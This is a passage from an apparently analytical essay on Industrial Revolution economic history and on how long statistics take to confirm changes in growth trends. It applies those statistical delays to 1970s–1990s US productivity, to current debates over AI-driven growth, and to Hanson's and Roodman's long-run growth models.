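Crafts found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose 15.9% and real earnings 11.6%, so there had been little growth for employers to keep. He also argued that Allen had used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share, which is:

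labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen had to adjust wages for the cost of living because good figures for the price of all British output did not yet exist. British manufactures, many of them exported, became cheaper relative to what workers bought, so wages rose more relative to the price of output than to the cost of living. Using newer figures for output prices, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly after 1800. Profits also grew, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners.

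Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause to population growth, which Allen also thought necessary to explain it. By Crafts's figures, population growth rose from 0.36% a year in 1700–70 to 1.13% in 1770–1820. The earlier economy could have supported a little under 0.5% without a fall in wages. By 1820 the population was 35% larger than it would have been at that rate. Crafts estimated that, in the earlier economy, this would have cut real wages by about 25% (with α at 0.7, the exact formula gives 19%), but they rose by 12%.

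Slow productivity growth and fast population growth together explain the wage stagnation better than a transfer from workers to employers does, but this depends on which wage estimates are right. Between 1780 and 1840, real wages rose 12% (Feinstein), 18% (Allen), 35% (Humphries and Weisdorf) or 46.5% (Clark), while output per worker rose about 38%. By Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output per worker, so they did not stagnate.

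### Dating growth from wages alone

Someone who tracked only wages would have announced a new growth regime far too early. Real wages rose 161% between 1270 and 1440, mostly because plague had killed so many workers, and then fell for a century and a half. After 1600, the same person would have recognized growth too late, because population growth absorbed much of the productivity gain. Clark's wage series began to rise strongly only around 1810, and Feinstein's and Allen's a few decades later, so if productivity growth began in 1600, strong wage growth followed more than two hundred years later.

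Wages could be just as misleading in a robot-driven takeoff. Robots that did the same work as people would add to the supply of labour, as population growth once did, but a census would not count them. If wages fell while the human population stayed the same, the equation would show falling productivity, even if output was growing rapidly.

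## What people noticed at the time

People who lived through the Industrial Revolution had only a few official counts and what they could see around them, since economists worked out the wage, population and output series long afterward. Visitors were describing Birmingham's new machines by the 1760s, but the leading economists of the next half-century expected growth to run into a limit.

### Why economists expected growth to stop

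In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a country could grow richer only until it had the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and location allowed. After that, wages and profits would both be low. Wrigley explains that Smith used interest rates to judge how close a country was to this limit, because profits were hard to observe and he reasoned that people lend cheaply when good investments are scarce. In Holland, the government could borrow at 2% and private borrowers at 3%. In England, the government paid 3% in peacetime, and private borrowers with good credit paid 3.5% to 4.5%. Smith concluded that Holland was nearly at its limit and England a little further away.

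This was a sensible use of the best precedent he had. The Dutch had led Europe in income for more than a century, and their growth did stall. The share of the Dutch population in towns of 5,000 or more fell from 33.9% in 1700 to 29.5% in 1800. But interest rates also fall when lending becomes safer or people save more, so a low rate was a poor guide to future growth.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that unchecked population would keep doubling, while food supply could grow only by the same amount each time. If population goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 while food goes from 1 to 2, 3, 4 and 5, food per person falls by more than two-thirds. Hunger or fewer births would stop population growth well before food per person fell that far.

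David Ricardo's 1817 version relied on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra worker on limited land adds less food than the last. He thought the "laws of nature" made this permanent.

A simple model that the British economist John Hicks drew from Smith's book shows how much depended on output per worker. A country starts the year with a stock of corn and uses all of it to pay its workers. Only a share of them, k, do productive work (the servants of rich landlords don't), and what they grow becomes next year's stock. If each productive worker grows p and every worker is paid w, the stock grows at the rate:

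g = k × p/w − 1

With k at 0.6 and p at 1.75 times the wage, growth is 0.6 × 1.75 − 1, or 5% a year. If p falls by just under 5% and nothing else changes, growth stops. Groenewegen (1977), in *Adam Smith and the Division of Labour*, points out that Smith expected p to rise as employers split work into narrower tasks, though only as far as the size of the market allowed, while Ricardo expected it to fall because of diminishing returns in farming.

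Wrigley thinks this reasoning was sound for every earlier economy. Land supplied food, wool, timber and leather, as well as the wood and charcoal burned to smelt metals, so the supply of land limited even manufacturing. Coal removed the limit because it stores the plant growth of millions of years. Wrigley estimates that all the plants in the country could have captured at most as much energy each year as there is in about 40 million tons of coal, and people could never have used much of that energy. British mines were already producing over 20 million tons of coal a year in the early nineteenth century.

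The change was well under way when Smith wrote. Wrigley reports in a VoxEU article that coal supplied 61% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s, and firewood less than 10%. Nobody at the time added up energy this way, and even if someone had, the total would not have shown that growth would last. *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*, a review of Wrigley's book in Times Higher Education, objects that coal does not explain why markets grew or why people kept inventing.

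Slow growth also made the economists' mistake easier to make. Crafts estimates that income per head rose only about 7% between 1760 and 1800, so Malthus had seen little evidence against his view. John Stuart Mill had less excuse in 1848, when he still wrote that diminishing returns must eventually apply to manufacturing because its materials came from the land. By Crafts and Mills's dating, output per head had by then been growing at about 1% a year for a quarter of a century. According to Wrigley, Karl Marx's generation was the first to see that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising.

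### How much did Smith know?

At a conference in Glasgow for the bicentenary of *The Wealth of Nations*, the American economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that Adam Smith had missed the Industrial Revolution. Two historians based in Britain, Asa Briggs and R. M. Hartwell, protested, and Hartwell maintained that Smith had been aware of it. In *Was Adam Smith a Monetarist or a Keynesian?* (1984), Kindleberger repeated his claim that Smith was "totally unaware" of the technological changes around him.

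Smith knew the Carron ironworks in Scotland and took the politician Edmund Burke to see it, according to *Did Adam Smith Ignore a Steam-Driven Pin Factory?* (2011). His book has a story about a boy who rigged an early steam engine to work its own valve. Smith also claimed that a watch movement that cost £20 in the mid-seventeenth century might cost £1 in his own day, a fall of 95%. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda tested this claim against the values of stolen watches in court records, in a 2016 paper excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*. They found that prices fell 1.3% a year, or about 73% over a century. Smith exaggerated the fall, but he had noticed real technical progress.

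Caton (1985) argues in *The Preindustrial Economics of Adam Smith* that *The Wealth of Nations* does not recognize industrial production, and that Smith's theory of prices leaves out the main feature of such production, costs that keep falling as technology improves. Caton cites early critics such as Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, in support. Smith's example of watches suggests that he knew of such cases, though he did not build a theory of growth on them.

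The inventions were also less visible in 1776 than their later fame suggests. Watt worked in Glasgow University's instrument workshop from 1756 to 1765, close to where Smith taught, but steam engines then mostly pumped water out of mines. The first engines with Watt's separate condenser went into commercial use in March 1776, the month Smith's book came out. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, agrees with Kindleberger that Smith showed no sign of knowing an industrial revolution was under way, but adds that his contemporaries didn't either.

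Smith's revisions are stronger evidence than the first edition that he missed the Industrial Revolution. Rothschild (2020), in *Adam Smith*, describes the additions he published in 1784, when cotton was growing fast, as almost entirely about overseas commerce. The 1789 edition still contained the passage about a "full complement of riches". Rothschild explains that Smith was following what looked like the great economic change of his time. The East India Company took over the finances of Bengal in 1765, and the Atlantic slave trade grew dramatically after 1763. About a third of *The Wealth of Nations* concerns empire, and three of the first four publications with Smith's name in their titles attacked his views on colonies or the India trade.

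"Totally unaware" is too strong, since Smith knew about machines and cheaper goods, but Kindleberger was right that Smith did not connect them with a lasting change in national growth. Hardly anyone could have done so in 1776, five years before the earlier of the two modern breaks in growth that Crafts and Mills identify.

### What other people saw

Lord Shelburne, a future prime minister, reported on Birmingham's metal trades in 1766. According to INET's *division of labour was common knowledge by the 1770s*, he attributed their success to stamping machines that replaced human labour, tasks simple enough for a child, and countless small improvements. In 1773 Matthew Boulton, later Watt's business partner, explained to Lord Warwick that splitting work into separate processes let British manufacturers compete with the Continent.

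People noticed the social effects next. According to the Open University, Thomas Percival, a Manchester doctor, pressed for better conditions in local cotton mills in 1796. Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802, two decades before the date Crafts and Mills give for the pickup in growth of output per head. In 1812 the poet Robert Southey linked the rise of manufacturing to selfishness.

The best-known description is by Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and statistician, in *A treatise on the wealth, power, and resources, of the British Empire* (1814). Mokyr quotes him saying that no one could contemplate the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years without "wonder and astonishment". That dates the start of the change to about 1784, within a few years of the dates that Hoffmann, Ashton and Rostow later took from statistics. In 1815 Robert Owen, who ran a large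 cotton mill, wrote that the cotton inventions had rapidly increased Britain's wealth and population. Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles* because he worried about its effect on jobs.

Mokyr cites these writers to argue that people at the time did notice the Industrial Revolution. He thinks historians who disagree have read too much Smith, Malthus and Jane Austen, who lived mostly in the south of England, far from the mills. He seems right, and Wrigley agrees that the classical economists knew about the new technology. But Colquhoun and Owen were describing manufactures, especially textiles. In Macpherson's estimate for 1783, cotton made up less than 2% of industrial output, so an observer could rightly marvel at cotton and still know very little about national growth.

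Admiration for British industry also did not make people expect its growth to continue. William Playfair had worked for Watt and invented the statistical line chart, so few people were better placed to recognize a rising trend. Yet in *An Inquiry into the Permanent Causes of the Decline and Fall of Powerful and Wealthy Nations*, Playfair (1807) looked for ways to prolong Britain's prosperity by studying the decline of earlier powers such as Rome and Holland.

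### What people could count

Customs officials had recorded overseas trade since the end of the seventeenth century, and their records showed exports climbing steeply after 1782. The customs records left out everything Britons made and sold at home. The government also had tax returns, but these covered only the goods and incomes it taxed.

Nobody had counted the population until 1801. In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price could still seriously argue that it had been shrinking since 1688, although it was growing quickly. Malthus wrote his essay before the first census, and nobody could calculate a growth rate from two full counts until the second, in 1811.

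Several people estimated national income for single years. Gregory King put income per head in 1695 at £7 16s. in England, £8 2s. 9d. in Holland and £5 18s. in France. Colquhoun filled his treatise with statistical tables. Such figures helped to compare countries or plan taxes, but they were too rough to show a change in growth. Suppose income per head really grows 0.5% a year for thirty years, or 16% in total. If the first estimate is 10% too high and the second 10% too low, income appears to fall by 5%. If the errors are reversed, it appears to rise by 42%, or 1.2% a year. Correcting for wartime inflation would have added another error, since there was no agreed price index.

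People at the time had no series of national output. In 1962, Deane and Cole published the first one to cover the whole period, and Wrigley calls their book pathbreaking for this reason. Ashton's widely admired economic history of the eighteenth century, published only seven years earlier, had not attempted to construct one.

### How the event got its name

The phrase "industrial revolution" is French. In a letter of 1799, the diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto announced that one had begun in France, which suggests that a name can be in use before the thing it describes has begun. In a 1922 article, the American economist Anne Bezanson identified several French uses that predate the writers usually credited with the phrase. By the 1820s, according to *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, French authors were comparing Britain's *révolution industrielle* with their own political one.

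The economist Adolphe Blanqui used the term "industrial revolution" in 1837 for the changes that followed the inventions of Watt and Arkwright, and the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne used it two years later. Engels wrote in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) that the revolution had created a new class of industrial workers. He wrote in German, and no English translation appeared until 1887. By then Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, had made the term familiar to English readers.

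Blanqui wrote about machines, Engels about class, and Toynbee about competition replacing medieval regulation. None of them had growth rates in mind. As Mokyr points out, the idea of an industrial revolution is decades older than its link with economic growth, so lower growth estimates do not show that Blanqui or Engels was wrong.

### Each generation's Industrial Revolution

In *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880-1980* (1984), the British historian David Cannadine argued that historians' accounts of the Industrial Revolution have followed the economic worries of their own time, and he identified four phases. From the 1880s to the 1920s, when poverty was a central political issue, Toynbee and his successors wrote mainly about the suffering that industry had caused. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* notes that this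 theme, in the work of the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, dominated writing on the subject in the early twentieth century. Between the wars, when mass unemployment drew attention to booms and slumps, historians looked for business cycles in the Industrial Revolution.

From the mid-1950s, scholars were concerned with how to make poor countries grow. Cannadine, reviewing *The Economic History of Britain since 1700* in the London Review of Books, recalled that development economics and the apparent success of the post-war welfare state had led them to look to Britain's past for guidance. Rostow's idea of take-off and the work of Deane and Cole belong to this phase. After the oil shock and slow growth of the 1970s, historians began to describe the Industrial Revolution as slower and more limited.

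Historians' accounts fit the economies of their own decades well, which should make readers suspicious of any account that fits too well. But the fit explains the questions historians asked better than it explains their answers. Harley's objection that Hoffmann had doubled the weights of cotton and iron would have been correct in any decade. And if historians simply projected their own economy onto the past, the technology boom of the late 1990s should have revived the idea of a take-off, but Antràs and Voth confirmed slow growth in a 2000 working paper, published as an article in 2003.

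The American economic historian Rondo Cameron wanted to drop the term "Industrial Revolution", which he called "grossly misleading" in "The Industrial Revolution: A Misnomer" (1982). One of his reasons, according to Katigbak's *The mythic and etymological origins of "The Industrial Revolution"*, was that inventors had improved machinery slowly and continuously across the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Cameron later added that economists and novelists writing before 1830 hardly mentioned any such event. John Clapham and Herbert Heaton, leading economic historians of the 1930s and 1940s, had also avoided the term.

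Mokyr replies that nobody in the Roman Empire claimed to be living in classical antiquity, and that Cameron's own textbook has a chapter on medieval Europe, although the label "Middle Ages" dates from 1688. These examples answer the argument from silence, but Cameron's complaint about speed is harder to dismiss, because "revolution" leads people to expect a jump in national output that does not appear in the figures. Historians have kept the name mainly because everyone knows roughly what it refers to.

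Crafts and Mills's dates put Deane and Cole's book 181 years after growth in total output accelerated and 140 years after growth in output per head did. Deane and Cole's estimate for the early nineteenth century turned out to be too high, which delayed agreement on the size of the change by about another thirty years.

| | Early instance | Wider recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the technology | 1766: Shelburne describes Birmingham's machines | 1802–15: the first Factory Act, then Colquhoun and Owen on the rise of manufactures |
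| Naming the event | 1799: Otto's letter; 1820s: French writers apply the name to Britain | 1884: Toynbee's lectures make the name common in English |
| Measuring the growth | 1930s: Hoffmann's index of industrial output | 1962: Deane and Cole's estimates for the whole economy |
| Agreeing on its size | 1982–85: Harley and Crafts revise growth downward | From the 1990s: most specialists accept slow growth before 1830, but still dispute the onset |

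## How long modern statistics take to confirm a change in growth

American officials and forecasters took roughly four to six years to accept the productivity slowdown of the early 1970s and the speed-up of the mid-1990s, even though they had quarterly figures for output and output per hour, which nobody had during the Industrial Revolution. Much of that delay was unavoidable, because growth varies so much from year to year that a change in its trend stands out only after several years of data.

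### Deriving the delay

Suppose that shocks to output are permanent, so each year's growth is the trend rate plus an independent surprise. Call the typical surprise σ and the change in trend growth δ, both in percentage points a year. The surprises partly cancel over time, so average growth over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. By the usual rule, a change stands out once it is two standard errors in size:

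δ = 2σ/√T, which gives T = (2σ/δ)²

A change half as large therefore takes four times as long to confirm.

If output instead returns to its trend after a shock, an observer can fit a straight line to the logarithm of output since the break and compare its slope with the old growth rate. The standard error of that slope is about s√(12/T³), where s is the long-run noise in the level of output. It shrinks quickly because each extra year adds a data point and also makes the line longer. Again setting the change equal to two standard errors:

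δ = 2s√(12/T³), which gives T = (48s²/δ²)^(1/3)

The long-run noise is larger than a single year's surprise because bad years come in runs. In Crafts and Mills's model of British GDP per head, the typical surprise is 5.46%. Each year's deviation from trend is that year's surprise plus 0.531 of the previous year's deviation and 0.159 of the deviation three years before. The effects of a surprise, added up over the years until it fades, total 1/(1 − 0.531 − 0.159), or 3.2, times its original size, so the long-run noise, s, is about 18%.

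Growth of British GDP per head rose by 0.76 points at the 1822 break, so the two delays are:

- Permanent shocks: (2 × 5.5/0.76)² = about 210 years
- Output returns to trend: (48 × 18²/0.76²)^(1/3) = about 30 years

On the first assumption, the 1822 acceleration would not be confirmed until the 2030s. On the second, someone with the modern series could have confirmed it in about 1852. Nobody had that data at the time, and even with it, Mill could not have confirmed the acceleration in 1848, when he still expected diminishing returns to prevail.

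### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that the old growth rate and the date of the break are known and that the noise stays the same size. They give the time at which an observer has an even chance of detecting the change, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the two-standard-error line as above it. Raising that chance to 80% doubles the delay if shocks are permanent and lengthens it by about a quarter if output returns to trend.

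Confirming a change in growth takes longer when its date is unknown, because searching for the date requires a higher threshold. Raising the threshold from two standard errors to three would make the delay 2.25 times as long if shocks are permanent.

Other assumptions make the British delays too long. By 1822, the typical surprise was probably smaller than the six-century average of 5.5%. With surprises of 3% and the same carry-over from year to year, the delays fall to 62 years and 20 years. The formula for output that returns to trend also leaves out how far output has risen above the old trend line. An observer who trusted the old line enough to measure from it would need about 19 years instead of 30, even with surprises of 5.5%.

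### The delay in a modern economy

Modern output is much steadier. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, put the standard deviation of annual US productivity growth at about the size of the shifts in its trend, which were roughly 1.5 points each. Taking σ as 1.5 and assuming permanent shocks gives these delays:

| Change in annual growth | Delay |
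|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 years |
| 1 point | 9 years |
| 2 points | 2¼ years |
| 3 points | 1 year |
| 10 points | First annual figure |

For a ten-point change the formula gives about a month, which in practice means that the first annual figure is enough, since ten points is almost seven times the usual noise. Robot factories would have to become a sizeable part of the economy before they could change its overall growth that much. A single year also can't prove that the change will last, since it may only be a recovery from a slump.

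Simon van Norden's simulations in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (2010) provide a check on the arithmetic. He generated thousands of artificial series resembling Canadian output per worker, raised the trend growth rate of each, and recorded how long a statistical test took to detect the increase. Canadian quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points at an annual rate, or about 0.85 points for a full year if quarters are independent.

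| Rise in trend growth | Delay from the formula | Delay in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 5.9 years | About 5 years |
| 1.4 points | 1.5 years | About 1.5 years |
| 2.8 points | 0.4 years | Under a year |

The simulated delays are also the times needed to reach a 50% chance of detection, so the comparison is fair, and the results agree closely. But van Norden supplied the test with the correct break date, which a real observer wouldn't know.

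### The slowdown of the 1970s

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew about 3% a year until the mid-1960s and about 1.5% a year in the 1970s. Economists now usually date the slowdown to 1973. With σ and δ both about 1.5 percentage points, the formula gives a delay of four years, so the slowdown should have been clear by about 1977.

The annual reports of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, are the best record of what officials believed. Edge and colleagues collected the Council's estimates of trend productivity growth, which fell from 2.8% a year in 1970 to 2.4% in early 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. By the formula's date, the Council had made just over half of its eventual cut, and it took two more years to make the rest. The economist George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977, and academics began to agree on a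 slowdown only at the end of the decade.

Many economists think this delay was harmful. In the usual account, which Kahn and Rich (2003) summarize in *Tracking the New Economy*, policymakers overestimated how much the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, and double-digit inflation followed. A government that fails to notice a slowdown can therefore do real damage even when annual growth falls by less than two percentage points.

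### The speed-up of the 1990s

Most economists now think productivity growth picked up again in about 1995. The table shows three groups' long-run forecasts at the start of each year. The Congressional Budget Office prepares forecasts for Congress, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters averages the views of private economists. The last two rows are discussed below.

| Trend growth, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
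|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Updating rule, real-time data | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Updating rule, revised data | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The forecasts fell slightly at first and then jumped in early 2000, four or five years after the speed-up began. Individual economists revised their estimates in a similar way. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1% in 1997. Robert Gordon's estimate was 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. In 2000 Gordon accepted that productivity had revived but argued that the improvement was mostly in computer manufacturing and partly a side effect of the boom. He withdrew that argument in 2003 but maintained that it had been defensible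 on the data then available.

Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule could reproduce most of these forecasts:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 1.3% and productivity then grows 2.5%, the new estimate is about 1.4%. The weight of 0.115 comes from an earlier study of GDP, so Edge and colleagues did not choose it to fit the forecasts. The rule still matched all three turning points in the survey of private forecasters, which suggests forecasters were responding to the productivity figures in roughly the way the rule describes.

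After a lasting change in growth, the rule closes half the gap between its estimate and the new growth rate in just under six years, and nine-tenths of it in 19. A weight of 0.22 would close half the gap in under three years, but the estimates would react more to single good or bad years. The right weight depends on how often the trend changes, which is hard to know from a few decades of data. One estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% confidence interval that includes zero, which would be the correct weight if the trend never changed.

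Slow learning may also change how faster growth shows up in economic data. In Edge and colleagues' model of the economy, if everyone immediately recognizes that productivity growth has risen, long-term interest rates rise and investment and employment fall sharply. If people learn gradually, the same change produces a long boom in investment and employment, as in the late 1990s. Anyone looking for a takeoff in investment or interest rates therefore has to allow for what investors already believe.

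### Later revisions

The last two rows of the table differ only in their data. The earlier of the two uses the data available each January, and the other uses the figures as they stood in February 2004. With the revised data, the estimate doesn't dip in 1997. Forecasters at the time saw no speed-up because the figures published then didn't show one.

The estimate of productivity growth for 1996 changed the most. Official statistics put it at 0.7% in January 1997, 1.3% a year later and 2.5% the year after that, and it has stayed near 2.5% since. Edge and colleagues' figures imply that, for 1994 to 2002, the first published growth rate differed from the 2004 version by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Some estimates were revised down, including the one for 2000, which fell from 4.4% to 2.8%.

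Some revisions come from late survey returns and others from new definitions. In late 1999, government statisticians changed how they measured output, which raised reported GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987–94 and 0.2 points for 1995–98. Private forecasters' long-run growth forecasts rose by 0.7 points between early 1999 and early 2000. When surveyed, the forecasters attributed an average of about 0.2 points of that rise to the new methods. Strong growth in 1998 and 1999 presumably accounts for much of the rest.

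In the 1970s the revisions had the opposite effect. The updating rule's estimate falls 1.2 points between 1970 and 1980 with real-time data, but only 0.6 with revised data. The slowdown looked worse at the time than it does now, yet officials still took years to accept it.

Canadian revisions are similar in size. Van Norden compared first estimates of four-quarter growth in output per worker with the figures published in 2009. The revisions had a standard deviation of 0.78 percentage points, against 1.10 for the growth rates. They also lowered average growth by about 0.2 points, from only 0.8% a year.

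Errors of 0.8 points that were independent from year to year would raise total noise from 1.5 to 1.7 points, and a one-point change would take almost 12 years to confirm instead of nine. But a new definition or a bad survey can affect several years in the same direction, and waiting longer doesn't average out that kind of error. For Canada, van Norden found strong evidence of a break in early 1999 that lasted until a GDP revision in May 2002 removed all of it.

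### Formal tests of the 1990s break

A statistical test might have detected the change sooner than forecasters, who use judgement. But Blinder and Janet Yellen recalled that as late as 1998, under normal tests, the rise in productivity growth still looked like an effect of the business cycle. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) searched for a break at an unknown date in monthly productivity data for durable goods manufacturing (products such as cars and machinery) from 1947 to early 2001. Van Norden reports that Hansen found a significant break in about 1994 for some series and 1997 for others. He found none in the early 1970s, though that may only mean that durable goods did not share in the general slowdown.

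Like smoothed trends, tests such as Hansen's are unreliable near the end of the data. Researchers usually ignore possible breaks in the last 15% of the sample, which for Hansen would have been the last eight years, but Hansen searched to within about three years of the end. When van Norden simulated series with no break, a search that close to the end found one at the 1% significance level more than twice as often as it should have. He recalculated Hansen's p-value, and it rose from 0.16% to 0.97%. The break is still significant at the 1% level, but van Norden had 54 years of monthly data. With ten years of data, false alarms were far more common.

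For the wider economy, the evidence was still mixed in 2004. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break in productivity growth using data up to 2003. The p-value was about 1% for the whole business sector and about 10% when they left out farming. That same year, Ray Fair argued that 1995 had merely been a low point in the business cycle, and that growth adjusted for the cycle had hardly improved between 1995 and 1999.

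James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, assumed that the economy switches between a high-growth and a low-growth regime, about 1.5 percentage points apart, and estimated the probability of being in each. They used data on pay per hour and consumption as well as productivity. Economic theory implies that all three should follow the same long-run trend, so a lasting change should appear in each of them.

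Kahn and Rich's model would have given a 69% probability of high growth with data up to the end of 1998, and more than 95% with data up to the end of 1999. That is only slightly earlier than the forecasters' jump in early 2000, even though the model had the advantage of revised data and was tuned on the whole period, including the speed-up itself. With only productivity and hours worked, the probability was still about 50% in 2002.

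The extra series helped the model detect changes in growth sooner but increased false alarms. Kahn and Rich report that the real-time probability of a return to high growth reached 72% in 1977, 82% in 1986 and 67% in 1992. With hindsight, the probabilities for those dates were 10% or less. Productivity usually grows fast as an economy recovers from a recession, and this rebound is easy to mistake for a new trend.

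The New York Fed later published regular updates of the model. The September 2006 update gave a probability of well under 10% that the economy had been in the low-growth regime in early 2006. By December 2008 the estimate for that quarter was over 95%, and 15 months later it was under 60%. Van Norden argues that the probability for a single quarter can keep changing for years, even after it has seemed almost certain.

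Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella are more confident. Their paper, *Following the Trend*, combines many economic series in one model and concludes that the model detects changes in long-run growth in a "timely and reliable manner" on real-time data. Using many series should reduce noise, so some improvement is likely. But the United States has had only a few clear changes in trend growth since 1945, which is a small sample for judging whether any method is reliable.

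### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

The same dispute is now under way about AI. In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with official figures, US nonfarm business productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the quarter itself, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, as output rose and hours hardly changed, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

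That gap of 0.7 points would matter a great deal if it lasted, but by the formula it would take about 18 years to confirm, and fewer than seven have passed. The standard error of average growth over the period so far is about 0.6 points, even if the old rate is known exactly. A single quarter is even weaker evidence. In Kahn and Rich's figures, quarterly growth after 1996 has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points at an annual rate, so 3.6% is well within the usual range around a 2.2% trend.

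The figures are also still changing. The Bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1% when it published its third-quarter estimate. Capital Economics, a consultancy, noted in March 2026 that productivity growth in 2025 had been stronger than first estimated. Statisticians had sharply cut their count of jobs, which meant that the same output had come from fewer hours than they had thought.

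Some people already credit AI with part of the improvement. In TrendMacro's *If you want growth and stock market performance* (2026), the investment strategist Donald Luskin claims that a productivity "supercycle" began in the second quarter of 2020 and will probably last another twenty years. He expects AI to sustain it, and says fewer programmers are already producing far more software. But he dates its start to more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't have started it.

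Economists at the Federal Reserve's regional banks have been more cautious. Kahn, Rich and Alexander Cline updated the regime model in the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) and put the probability of a high-growth regime at 41%. They wrote that the model had detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, though later reversals suggest that the 2005 signal was not very stable. In February 2025, the Cleveland Fed reported Rich as saying that it would take several more quarters of data to tell whether AI was driving a lasting rise.

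The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, gives a more recent estimate from a similar model. With data to the end of 2025, the model put the probability of high growth at 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on TFP. Extra equipment for workers raises labour productivity but not TFP. Abdelrahman and Foerster think heavy spending on AI may be giving workers better tools without yet making the economy more efficient overall. A robot-driven takeoff would also come largely from adding machines, so TFP might be a poor measure for detecting one.

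Abdelrahman and Foerster nevertheless see reason for "cautious optimism". When they gave their model only the data up to 1997, its results were similarly uncertain, labour productivity again gave the stronger signal, and a boom followed. The resemblance is weak evidence, since Kahn and Rich's probabilities also rose in 1977, 1986 and 1992, when no boom followed.

FXStreet's *A bolder blend* (2025) offers explanations that don't involve AI. It suggests that people have been starting more businesses and changing jobs more often, which moves workers into jobs where they produce more, and that a labor shortage pushed firms to adopt new methods. It also attributes the improvement to TFP and finds that capital's contribution changed little, which is nearly the opposite of the San Francisco Fed's account. The two cover different periods, and the San Francisco Fed corrects TFP for how intensively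 firms use their workers and machines. Economists still disagree about which component of productivity has sped up, so they are unlikely to agree soon on whether AI is the cause.

The data can rule out a much larger change. A ten-point rise in trend growth would be impossible to miss. If trend growth had already risen by three points, from 1.5% to 4.5%, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of a year as weak as the latest one.

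## Rules for declaring a new growth regime

A statistical test can show that growth has changed, but someone still has to decide how large a change counts as a new growth regime. Researchers who study AI have proposed several thresholds, often by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. They disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was one of a few separate jumps in growth or part of a single acceleration that began thousands of years earlier.

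### Separate modes or one acceleration

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated the history of world output as a series of modes, each with its own constant growth rate. His simplest version adds them up:

world output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here t is the year, D₁ is the doubling time of one mode, and c₁ sets its size. Each new mode starts tiny and eventually outgrows the rest, like the modern sector in Mokyr's example. Hanson dated the start of each mode to the year it became the largest.

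He also combined the modes with a formula that allows sharper or smoother transitions, joining two modes, x and y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger a makes the change more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest part from | Doubling time, flexible formula | Largest part from |
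|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their dates for industry differ by more than a century. Hanson found the unnamed mode hard to interpret and thought it served mainly to slow the transition. When he refitted the flexible version using only data up to 1900, the date for industry moved from 2020 to about 2060, while its doubling time hardly changed. A mode's growth rate is therefore much easier to estimate than its onset.

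In the flexible version, each mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next transition were similar, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, Hanson says the record "weakly suggests" such a transition within a century. This caution is warranted because the forecast rests on three ratios, one of which compares early human growth with the growth of animal brains.

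David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single acceleration instead. Without its random shocks and its allowance for depreciation, his model is:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world output, s is a constant and B is the feedback exponent. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, because it can put more people and resources into finding new ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

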